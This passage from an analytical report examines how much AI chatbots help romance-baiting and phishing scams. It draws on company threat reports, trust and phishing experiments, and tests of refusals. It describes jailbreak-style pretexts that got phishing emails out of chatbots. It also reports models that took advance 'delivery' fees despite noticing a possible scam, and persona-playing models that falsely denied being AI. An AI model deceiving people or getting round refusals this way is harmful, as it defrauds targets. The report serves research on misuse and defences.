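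Meta also has its own chatbot, Meta AI, and has published a month of data on prompts that its cyber misuse classifier flagged. Almost 92% of them involved software for exploiting security flaws, while social engineering techniques each appeared in fewer than 5%. Romance scammers could still be using Meta AI without appearing in this data, because the classifier targets requests such as phishing kits and cloned websites and would not flag a request to translate "I missed you today".

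In March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, the dating company Match Group and others signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) (Courington, 2026, *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*). The signatories agree to share information about scam trends and detection where the law permits, for example through a platform called the Global Signal Exchange. The commitments are voluntary, and none requires a company to publish how many scammers it finds among the users of its AI models. The signatories also ask governments to protect companies from liability when they act against scams in good faith, which suggests that legal risk still discourages some sharing.

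OpenAI and Meta have each shared information about scammers that helped the other investigate, and the Poipet case began with WhatsApp. Meta also gave the Thai police data about suspicious activity, according to Axios' *Meta, Thai police shut down 150,000 scam accounts* (2026), and that operation contributed to 21 arrests. A larger operation later in 2026 removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and contributed to 63 arrests.

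These numbers are small compared with the industry's workforce, and Meta concludes that disruption tends to displace scammers and rarely eliminates them. Sharing could benefit research more, by connecting records that different companies hold. An AI company has records of which replies a model drafted, a messaging company of which accounts sent messages to whom, and a bank of who paid. Together, the companies could test whether targets who received AI-written messages paid more often, but nobody has published such a comparison.

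### How much the cases leave out

Anthropic warns that the cases it reports are the "most notable and novel" it has found, not typical misuse. The difference between OpenAI's translation cases from 2025 and the automated dating apps from 2026 is therefore not good evidence of a trend, since the dating apps may have appeared in a report because they were unusual.

The number of cases is not very informative either. OpenAI reported on over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but these include hackers and propagandists as well as scammers, and a network can have a handful of accounts or hundreds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has been actively banning users if they're suspected of malicious activities* notes that OpenAI did not specify in its February 2025 report how many accounts it had removed in total, or over what period. Without that figure, a rise in published cases could mean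 more scammers, better detection or more staff to write reports.

Figures for individual operations come from sources of very different quality:

| Operation | Reported reach or takings | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting accounts, 2025 | Single payments in the thousands of dollars | Chats the scammers put into ChatGPT |
| "Wrong Number" | No figure, but some victims demanded refunds | Translated chats and outside reports |
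| "Date Bait" | Hundreds of targets at a time, thousands of dollars a day | Scammers' messages to ChatGPT |
| "False Witness" | Thousands of dollars from individual victims | Scammers' messages to ChatGPT |
| Poipet network | Hundreds of targets, individual losses in the thousands of dollars | Scammers' messages to ChatGPT |
| Telegram bot | Over 10,000 monthly users | Anthropic does not explain |
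| GTG-15001 | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Anthropic's investigation |

All the figures for money come from the scammers. They had little reason to lie to ChatGPT, but they were often drafting reports for a boss, and a worker who faces a beating for poor results has a strong reason to exaggerate. A "kill" value is also the amount scammers plan to take from a victim, rather than an amount the victim has paid. OpenAI says it could not verify any of these sums.

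The FBI has published warnings about the fake law firms in "False Witness", and Meta found activity related to the romance-baiting accounts on its own platform, apparently from a newly established compound. This outside confirmation is good evidence that the scams were real, but it doesn't show how they would have gone without ChatGPT.

The romance-baiting case is unusual because OpenAI also described failures. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the scammer to leave them alone, and some comments on social media got no response. OpenAI published only examples, not a count of how many conversations ended this way, so researchers cannot compare the rate with that of scammers who wrote without a model.

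Companies also lose track of scammers who switch to another company's model. GTG-15001 used models from several providers at once, and OpenAI notes that other groups use different models for different parts of their work. A company cannot tell from its own records whether a banned user has moved to a competitor or given up.

OpenAI has found that large scam centres often try to start again after a ban. One Cambodian operation told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which many people take as a sign of AI writing. After WhatsApp closed another operation's investment groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages telling their targets that the groups had closed because a competitor had falsely reported them.

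### Three scam checks for every scam?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. This version of the estimate compares how often each use occurs, but at least two others make different comparisons. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, from the week before, compares people who protect themselves with attempts by scammers. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025), a summary of a talk by Stubbs, compares "scam-detection interactions" with attempts at misuse.

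A person who checks a suspicious text may send a single message, while a scam worker may send hundreds a day. If OpenAI counts each worker's account as one attempt, the ratio of scam checks to scam attempts could be three to one even though scammers send far more messages.

The newsletter's figure of about 15 million scam-check messages a month allows a rough test. If both sides of the ratio count messages, scammers sent at least 5 million a month. Divided among 300,000 workers, 5 million messages is about 17 each a month, or fewer than one per shift.

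This estimate is hard to reconcile with the testimony that workers used ChatGPT every day. If only 50,000 of them sent 50 messages a shift for 26 shifts a month, they would send 65 million messages, and scam messages would outnumber scam checks by more than four to one. Daily use may have been less common than the testimony suggests, but it seems more likely that the estimate covers only the misuse OpenAI recognized, or that it does not count both uses in messages. None of the estimate's three versions includes a method that would settle this.

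Even a correct ratio would not measure net harm, which depends on how many checks prevent a loss and how many scam messages cause one that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the ratio is three to one, with 15 million checks and 5 million scam messages a month, and each victim loses $9,000, the newsletter's average for investment scams. If one check in 10,000 prevents a loss, ChatGPT prevents $13.5 million in losses a month. If one scam message in 10,000 creates an extra victim, it causes $4.5 million in losses, but if one in 1,000 does, it causes $45 million.

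Many people who ask ChatGPT whether a message is a scam would probably have ignored the message anyway. Others could have got the same answer from a relative or a search engine, just as scammers could have used Google Translate. ChatGPT can also misjudge whether something is a scam, although OpenAI saw it correctly identify each of the scams in its October report for at least some users.

The people who most need to ask an AI whether a message is a scam may not ask. A target who has fallen in love with a persona no longer sees the messages as suspicious. The newsletter cites a survey of 1,034 American adults in which older people were more worried about scams than adults in general, but only 16% of them had used AI to spot one, compared with 36% of all adults.

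### Does distribution matter more than the text?

OpenAI suspects that the way a scam reaches people often matters more than whether AI wrote the messages. In "Date Bait", it considers targeted advertisements a key reason people responded. It also cites an influence operation called "Fish Food", where some posts that a model had generated in the same batch got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. This was probably because some of the accounts that posted them were much more popular.

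AI wrote all the posts, so AI authorship cannot explain why some did better than others. The comparison does not show how many views the same accounts would have got with posts written by people. Views also measure the contact stage, where a language model has the least to add. After a good advertisement brings a man to the receptionist, a person or a model still has to keep him interested.

Scammers can advertise on a huge scale. Internal Meta documents put users' exposure to "higher risk" scam advertisements at 15 billion a day, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*. An operation with money for advertisements can therefore find targets without a chatbot, but a chatbot can talk to targets only if the operation has some way to reach them.

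AI can also improve a scam's distribution. The operators of a Nigerian investment scam asked ChatGPT how to use social media advertisements to reach wealthy people in Latin America, and had it compare the proposed text with a platform's rules. If the advice worked, the model contributed to some of the success that would otherwise be attributed to advertising alone. To separate the model's effect from that of advertising, a researcher would have to show the same advertisements to similar people and vary only whether a human or a model replies to those who respond.

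## Experiments comparing models with human scammers

Unlike threat reports and interviews, an experiment can compare people and models under the same conditions. Only one published trial seems to have done this over several days of scam-style conversation. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was a language model. The model earned more trust than the human partner and persuaded more people to install an app. The trust result is fairly strong for such a small trial, but the app result is weaker than the paper suggests.

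### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from the first author's university community. Four took part only in a pilot. Of the 32 who enrolled in the main trial, 10 withdrew, which left 22 people from 12 countries, most of them with a university degree. They believed the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant texted both partners on WhatsApp for seven days and had to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each one.

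Both partners followed a plan based on scam playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the conversation platonic. The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training, and chatted with participants as part of their regular work. The AI partner played either Jairam, a software engineer from Mumbai, or Ananya, a social media consultant from Delhi. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o inside a program that kept track of earlier days and imitated the style and timing of human texting. It sometimes forgot a participant's name, but participants readily accepted its excuse of being forgetful.

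On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then rated both partners on several trust scales:

| Scale | What it asks about | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the partner would listen and be safe to confide in | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Feeling close, more positive or less lonely | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.076 | 0.40 |
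| Virtual trust | Trusting the partner online and sharing personal details | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The model scored higher on every scale. Gressel and colleagues label the effect sizes r, which normally means a correlation, but the numbers match a different measure, Cohen's d for paired data:

d = average difference between the two ratings / standard deviation of the differences

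A d of 0.64 is a moderate effect, although a correlation of that size would be very large. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.64 would mean that about 16 of the 22 participants trusted the model more. The overall result would also remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running five tests, since 5 × 0.007 is 0.035, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

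However, the model did best on the scales where a good listener would score well. Its lead was smaller and not statistically significant on keeping promises and on the scale that most directly measures whether participants felt they could trust the partner. These two measures seem closer to what a scammer needs when asking for money.

### Ten installations against four

Gressel and colleagues report that 46% of participants installed the model's app and 18% installed the human's, and they call this difference significant. With 22 participants, that is about ten people and four people. They give no test for the difference, and we cannot calculate an exact p-value because they do not report how many people installed both apps.

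We can still calculate the possible range. Someone who installed both apps, or neither, tells us nothing about which partner was more persuasive. The exact test for paired data (McNemar's test) therefore looks only at people who installed one app and not the other. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be as likely to have chosen the model's app as the human's. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

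| Installed both | Only the model's app | Only the human's app | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The result is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. If the two decisions were unrelated, we would expect about two people to have installed both, which would give a p-value of 0.11. The true overlap may be higher, because some people are more willing than others to install whatever a friend recommends. But even with full overlap, one fewer installation of the model's app would have raised the p-value to 0.06.

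The best estimate is still that the model was more than twice as persuasive. The trial was too small to distinguish a large advantage from chance, but that does not mean there was no difference. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-enabled fraud, nevertheless cites the percentages as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators. Gressel and colleagues conclude more cautiously that models "may match humans in building emotional trust".

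### Other differences between the partners

The partners recommended different apps, a problem that a larger trial with the same design would still have had. The human suggested a puzzle game, while the model suggested a productivity app for tracking habits, which it had mentioned two days earlier as a friend's project that it was helping to improve. Some people may have wanted a habit tracker more than a puzzle, or found it harder to refuse a favour for a friend. If each partner had recommended each app to half of its participants, the researchers could have separated the effect of the partner from that of the app.

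The model also gave participants more attention than the human partners did. It was available all day, while the human partners were university staff or students with little to gain from a stranger's trust. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model rather than the human, and one called the model's company "almost addictive". Scam workers have quotas to meet, so they would probably reply more often than these human partners did, and they also have months of practice.

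The paper does not report how many human partners there were. If only three people did all the chatting, the result would depend heavily on how charming they were, and recruiting more participants would not fix this.

Both partners had an easier task than a scammer does. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants might have installed the app because they thought it was part of the study. Participants also had to keep chatting to receive their payment, whereas a real target can stop replying at any time. Finally, the app was free, while scammers usually ask for money.

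The 10 withdrawals matter for the same reason. Gressel and colleagues attribute them to lack of time or interest rather than to any harm from the study, but a scammer fails when a target loses interest. If we count all 32 people who enrolled and assume that nobody who left installed anything, the installation rates fall to 31% and 13%.

After the survey, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 participants answered correctly. If everyone had guessed at random, the chance of 20 or more correct answers would have been below one in 10,000. Gressel and colleagues attributed the result to hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities they had explained away at the time. Explaining them away may be why participants had not acted on their doubts, but they could only have identified the AI in hindsight if they remembered real differences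 between the partners. A warning that a new online friend might be a chatbot could therefore help some targets, at least against models of that generation.

Gressel and colleagues acknowledge many of these limitations. They argue that their participants were probably more digitally literate than typical targets, so other people may be easier to deceive. This is plausible, but typical targets could be easier for both the model and the human to deceive, so it is no reason to expect the model's lead to be larger among them. They also point out that many participants chatted for longer than required, and that a frontline worker only needs to build enough trust to hand the target over to a senior operator. The point about the handover is a good defence of using a week of conversation without any theft, since the trial imitates the frontline worker's job.

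### Phishing experiments

Phishing experiments are easier to run because researchers only need to send an email and count who clicks the link. These experiments test only the contact stage of a scam.

The best-known comparison with human writers dates from 2024. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, who expected marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25:

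| Who wrote the email | Personalization | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers, with edits to pass email filters | Slight | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| AI alone | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | A separate email for each person | 56% |

The AI emails clearly beat ordinary spam, but their tie with the experts' email is less informative because the groups were so small that the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points either way. The experts' email also offered research positions to people at universities, so it suited the audience without anyone researching individual recipients.

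The time savings also depend on whether the human-written emails are personalized. Heiding and colleagues needed 2 minutes and 41 seconds to check an AI email, compared with 34 minutes to write a personalized one by hand. But the experts in the trial wrote a single email for all 25 recipients, and it drew about as many clicks as the AI emails. If it took ten minutes to write, that was 24 seconds per recipient. The researchers expect a shared email to work less well on a larger and more varied audience, but it is the more relevant comparison for a scam company that sends everyone the same wrong-number text.

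Other researchers had already found similar results in a larger test. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports that emails written by a model were at least as effective as those written by people when tested on about 9,000 employees of an educational organization.

Clicks also depend on the story in the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a 2017 experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent eight kinds of phishing email to 7,225 students. On average 13.3% clicked, but when the email threatened their course registration, 37.3% did, nearly three times the average. So if a model and a person use different stories, a difference in clicks may have little to do with who wrote the email.

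In 2025, Reuters journalists and the researcher Fred Heiding tested AI-written emails on older people. One email invited them to learn about a fictional charity called the Silver Hearts Foundation, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. The reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to fool someone, according to MediaPost. The recipients were 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California, who knew they were in a study about emails.

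In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report that 12 of the 108 volunteers, or 11%, clicked on a link. Most volunteers received more than one email, so the rate per email was only about 4.5%. Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks from 91 sent, Grok's three from 83 and Claude's one from 22, while 73 emails by ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because only five of the nine different emails drew any clicks, according to Carrier Management (2025), and their stories differed.

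More importantly, no group received emails written by people. The test shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people even when they know they are in a study, but not that AI made the emails more effective, since 11% might also have clicked on nine emails the reporters wrote themselves.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a study that compared personalized emails written by a model with real phishing emails from a public collection, using participants' ratings instead of clicks. Participants rated the model's emails as less suspicious. Among the model's emails, the ones rated most suspicious included those that used romantic or sexual bait, used scare tactics, or offered a favour in exchange for information. This is weak evidence that results from work-related phishing may not apply to romance scams.

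### Persuading people to part with money

The strongest evidence that models can out-persuade skilled people comes from outside scam research. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In one, 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

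Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1) is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The canvassers were professionals who could win cash prizes, which makes them a much stronger comparison group than the human partners in the seven-day trial.

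Still, giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from losing $450,000. The charity was also real, so the model could persuade people with facts about the charity's work. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation. One persuasive chat may therefore not have a lasting effect, though this matters less for a scammer who stays in touch every day.

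Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why the models were more persuasive, using conversations about British politics. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

This finding matters for romance-baiting because people do not court each other in 300-word messages. The model in the seven-day trial wrote 10 to 30 words at a time and waited before answering. A model that has to text like a person may lose much of the advantage it has in a single conversation, but its speed could still let it hold many more conversations at once. The experiment may also understate how persuasive scam workers are, because its human persuaders could not paste in text, while scam workers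 routinely paste from scripts.

People who trust an adviser more do not necessarily give more money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Those who had discussed it with ChatGPT rated their adviser as much more trustworthy than those who had talked to a person did (d = 0.92, a larger effect than in the seven-day trial). They pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

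Nobody had told these advisers to push for a donation, and when they suggested an amount, the model's and the humans' were almost the same. The fundraising model, by contrast, had instructions to persuade, so the two results are compatible. But they show why we can't infer from trust scores how much money a scammer would take.

Investment is closer to romance-baiting than charity is. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance experiments, participants divided imaginary money between two invented funds and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. They were more likely to stake the bonus after chatting with the model than after reading one-sided information cards. Instructing the model to use manipulative tactics made no significant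 difference to how likely they were to stake it.

Unlike a human scammer, the cards cannot answer questions, so the comparison by Akbulut and colleagues measures how much a conversation with a model adds to static text. Their results for India differed from those for Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Scammers target people in many countries, and results from a trial in one country may not hold in others.

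Some researchers avoid the ethical problems by having models play the targets as well. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 such conversations. These simulations are easy to run, but a model giving in to a scammer is weak evidence of whether a lonely person would. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), scams designed by people succeeded against an AI agent 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best model-designed ones. The models tended to ask for implausibly large sums without building up to them. A scam worker with a playbook already knows to start small, which suggests that a person and a model together might do better than the model alone.

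Phone calls have received less attention, and romance-baiting rarely depends on them. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes an earlier system, ViKing, whose automated calls got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates in controlled experiments.

### Replacing a worker and helping one

The seven-day trial and the fundraising experiment measured how well a model does in place of a person. This is the right comparison for a company that wants to replace its workers, but in most of the compounds that researchers know about, a person still runs the conversation and uses ChatGPT for help. To measure how much that helps, researchers would have to compare workers using an LLM with the same workers using older tools.

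The two comparisons can give different results. A model may beat an untrained person but add little for a worker who has good scripts. Or it may be no better than a fluent speaker but still greatly help a worker who doesn't know the target's language. The seven-day trial took place entirely in English with people who spoke it well, so it did not test translation, the most common use in OpenAI's scam cases.

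Trials that compare single conversations can also miss the time a chatbot saves. Suppose a worker with translation software holds 40 conversations at once and wins the trust of 5% of the targets, or two people. If a chatbot lets the same worker hold 60 conversations with the same success rate, the worker wins the trust of three people. Output rises by half, but a trial that measured only the success rate would show no effect.

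No published trial appears to have compared scam-style conversations that workers held using a language model with ones the same workers held using older tools. The phishing group in which people corrected AI-written emails comes fairly close, but it covered only a first message, and different people received different kinds of email.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested coaching. They gave 43 debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters then had to argue without the tool, and their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). This suggests that people learn little from watching a persuasive model. But a scam worker doesn't need to learn from ChatGPT if they can paste its answer, which the experiment didn't test.

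### How to test assistance ethically

To test how much a chatbot helps human scammers, researchers could recruit people with customer service experience to write to volunteers in a language the recruits barely speak. Each recruit would work some shifts with scripts, web search and translation software, and others with the same tools plus a chatbot. Shift order, volunteers and personas would be assigned at random, and every recruit would make the same request at the end. The translation software would have to predate ChatGPT, since current translation services may use language models.

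The volunteers should know beforehand that their partner may have an invented identity, use writing software and try to persuade them of something. This would make them warier than real targets, but equally so in both conditions, so the comparison would still be fair. The conversations should stay platonic. The safeguards from the seven-day trial would also suit this experiment: screening for distress, keyword alerts, human review of the chats twice a day, and a full explanation at the end, with the option for volunteers to delete their data.

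The final request could involve an invented fund instead of an app. Writers would ask volunteers to put part of a £5 study bonus into the fund, and the researchers would repay everyone in full. Volunteers should be free to stop replying without losing their pay, so that the trial also measures how well writers keep people interested. The main result would be the number of volunteers who invest per hour of the writer's work, because it reflects both persuasion and speed.

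Such a trial would need many more than 22 people. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 18% to 28% would require about 275 conversations with each set of tools if all the conversations were independent. Conversations by the same writer are not fully independent, so 400 would be safer. Forty writers could reach this number if each held ten conversations with each set of tools, for a total of 800. Hackenburg and colleagues collected about 1,000 conversations for most of their groups of human persuaders, so this is feasible for a well-funded team.

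Biosecurity researchers have faced similar problems when testing whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends observing participants directly, with clear rules for when observers should step in. In a scam trial, observers could record how often writers use a draft unchanged, correct it or ignore it. Researchers should not publish the conversations together with their outcomes, because others could use this data to train more persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly for this reason.

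The same biosecurity paper also stresses that uplift to a group can matter as much as uplift to an individual. A second version of the scam trial could therefore test teams. In each team, ten writers would gain volunteers' trust and then hand them over to one colleague, who would make the final request. If the writers' chatbots doubled the number of handovers but the colleague could not keep up, the researchers would observe the senior-staff bottleneck directly.

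## Tests of refusals, filters and other safeguards

AI companies can reduce how much their models help scammers only if their safeguards detect scammers' requests. A request for an email that cheats pensioners is easy to detect, but most of what scam workers type into chatbots resembles ordinary conversation, such as "Did you sleep well?"

### How visible the fraud is in each task

The ratings in this table are rough judgements about a single request, seen on its own.

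| Task | Who else asks for it | How visible the fraud is |
|---|---|---|
| Translating chat messages | Couples, migrants, traders | Hardly at all |
| Polishing a draft | Anyone unsure of their English | Hardly at all |
| Writing a persona | Novelists, game designers | Slightly |
| Drafting replies in a persona's voice | Companion apps, shy daters | Slightly, until the chat turns to investments |
| Demanding a payment | Landlords, lawyers, debt collectors | Often, depending on the pretext |
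| Forging documents | Makers of film props | Usually |

OpenAI found that scammers mostly used ChatGPT for simple jobs such as translation. These jobs are also the hardest to recognize as scam work, so refusals barely affect front-line staff. Refusals could do more against senior staff, who demand the payments and whose time often limits what a company earns. But senior staff had ways to demand money before they had chatbots, so a refusal may delay them by only a few minutes.

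Heiding and Lermen argue that it is generally impossible to tell a message's intent from its content alone, because a malicious message and a legitimate one can be identical. If so, training a smarter model will not solve the problem, because the text does not contain the necessary information.

### What the providers forbid

AI companies' usage policies prohibit much more than their models refuse. Anthropic bans the use of Claude for "fraudulent activities, schemes, scams, phishing or malware", and Google bars people from using Gemini to produce deceptive or fraudulent content. OpenAI has anti-fraud rules, trains its models to refuse requests that break them, and has investigators who cut off violators. The three companies described these rules to Reuters for a September 2025 article, which Carrier Management reprinted. OpenAI and Anthropic were still closing scammers' accounts in 2026.

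Under such rules, using a chatbot to translate a greeting for a romance scam is a violation, just as using one to forge a passport is. The model will still translate the greeting, but the policy lets the company close the account once it learns what the greeting was for.

Chatbots generally check a request in three steps, according to Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023. Filters examine the request before it reaches the model, the model may refuse it, and further filters examine the answer. Willner told Reuters that these defences were "deeply imperfect", partly because a company that blocks too many legitimate requests loses customers to its competitors.

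### Openly fraudulent requests

In the 2025 Reuters test, reporters asked six chatbots for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all six wrote such emails after mild persuasion or a simple pretext. Their refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request but carried it out a few minutes later, and Gemini turned down one journalist but helped another with a similar email on the same day. Google said it retrained Gemini after Reuters reported the results.

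The reporters did not send every chatbot the same set of requests, so their test doesn't measure how often each one refuses. Heiding and Lermen sent six models 40 requests each, spread across four categories. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. The other four models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, each complied with 70% or more of the requests in at least one category.

These percentages are imprecise because each category had only ten requests. If a model complied with seven of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate runs from 40% to 89%. The requests in one category also didn't mention a criminal purpose, so an honest person could have made some of them.

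A refusal rate can overstate how well refusals prevent misuse, because people can ask again. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. For a phishing email, one answer may be enough, since the scammer can send it to thousands of people. A romance-baiting worker needs new replies all day. If the model refused one request in ten, a worker who needs 500 replies a shift would run into 50 refusals. Refusals would therefore disrupt romance-baiting more than phishing, but a model has much less reason to refuse romance-baiting requests.

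Current models refuse most openly harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. In the Claude app, 99.5% of responses to harmful requests were harmless. Through the API, without added instructions, 94.7% were harmless, so the failure rate was about 11 times as high. This difference matters for scams because vendors of scam software connect through APIs and write their own instructions.

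The model refused only 0.34% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects in the app and none through the API, so its caution did not make it much less useful to honest people. These rates combine many kinds of harm, and a model could do better or worse on fraud than on drugs or violence. Anthropic ran the tests without the monitoring it adds in practice. Its reviewers found that in longer conversations the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

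### Requests that hide their purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute asked 14 models for help with romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). Each test had 12 requests that followed the crime from planning to expansion. The institute compared a version that stated the criminal purpose with one that gave an innocent reason.

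An AI grader scored how usable 20,088 responses were, from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost alone). Of these, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning that a scammer could use the material immediately.

Hiding a request's criminal purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points. For identity theft, the score rose from 1.17 to 1.89. The increase was smaller for romance scams and executive impersonation, partly because the models gave slightly more help with these even when the request was openly criminal. Mai and colleagues suggest that the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear for social tasks than for technical ones.

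The researchers conclude that the information the models provide helps relatively little unless users make an extensive effort to get past the safeguards. This seems right about information, although the researchers relied on experts to judge what a web search would find instead of testing people with a search engine. But scam companies already have manuals, and they need someone to write and translate hundreds of messages a day. The researchers did not measure how much of that labour a model saves, and a good translation of a friendly message would presumably score low on a scale for criminal usefulness.

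### Refusal is not the only way to protect a target

In Squire's delivery-fee experiment with free garden furniture, the instructions described the seller's job without calling it a scam. The table gives the outcomes of each model's 120 conversations:

| Model | Weights | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Took money in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 120 | 0 | 0 |
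| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Muse Spark | Open | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 | Open | 0 | 12 | 89 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | Closed | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Open | 0 | 1 | 92 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 13 | 4 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0 | 10 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 1 | 2 | 104 |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer left or the two sides settled nothing.

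Opus took money in advance about a third as often as Sonnet, usually because it dropped the advance fee and agreed that the buyer would pay on delivery. It refused or warned the buyer in only seven conversations, so counting refusals alone would make it look almost as unsafe as Sonnet. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the other person's money. A test for romance-baiting could similarly count how often a model steers a target towards an investment.

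Recognizing a possible scam did not always stop the models. In 472 conversations, the model acting as the seller treated the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of these it still took the money. Sonnet took the money in 65 of the 105 conversations where it had noticed a possible scam. In one, it reasoned that it did "intend to deliver" furniture it had no way of delivering. Squire observes that such models judged their own honesty when they should have considered the buyer's risk.

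The instructions never stated that the furniture did not exist. Charging for delivery in advance is suspicious, but some honest sellers do it, and the test did not include a clearly honest seller. So we can't tell whether Grok's perfect score reflects good judgement or a readiness to refuse anyone who asks for a deposit. The buyers were also models, and their instructions made most of them easy to persuade, so the payment rates do not predict how people would behave.

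Grok's result also shows how quickly rankings become outdated. Reuters had little trouble getting phishing emails from Grok in 2025, but Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of Squire's conversations in 2026. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't reliably measure progress, but it is a good reason not to choose a "safe" model based on last year's tests.

### Asking a model whether it is human

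A target could ask whether they are talking to a machine. Gressel and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, all of which had instructions to play a human. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each in separate sessions. The models did not identify themselves as AI in any of the 300 answers.

The calculation used for the 34 insiders' unanimous answers also applies here. With no disclosures in 100 attempts, the highest disclosure rate still plausible at the 95% level is about 3% per model. But if each model always gives the same kind of answer to a given question, there are only five independent observations per model, and the upper limit for a new question rises to 45%. Still, it would be surprising if a slightly different wording led to a disclosure, since the five questions ranged from a casual enquiry to a complaint that the deception was unethical.

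The three models are now old and newer ones may behave differently, but there is little sign that the problem has gone away. The Claude personas on the dating apps that Anthropic investigated in 2026 stayed in character in almost every exchange it sampled. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, complies more often than recent Claude models when a customer instructs it to assert something false that it judges to be low in harm.

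A model that always told the truth about itself would help against automated chat, but not against the copying and pasting that most insiders described. If a target asks a worker who uses ChatGPT whether they are a bot, the worker can truthfully type "no" without consulting the model.

Gressel and colleagues suggest that people could instead give their chat partner a task that humans do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Such a task may stop working as models improve. It also fails to catch a human scammer, and passing it could make the target trust the scammer more.

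### Filters on finished conversations

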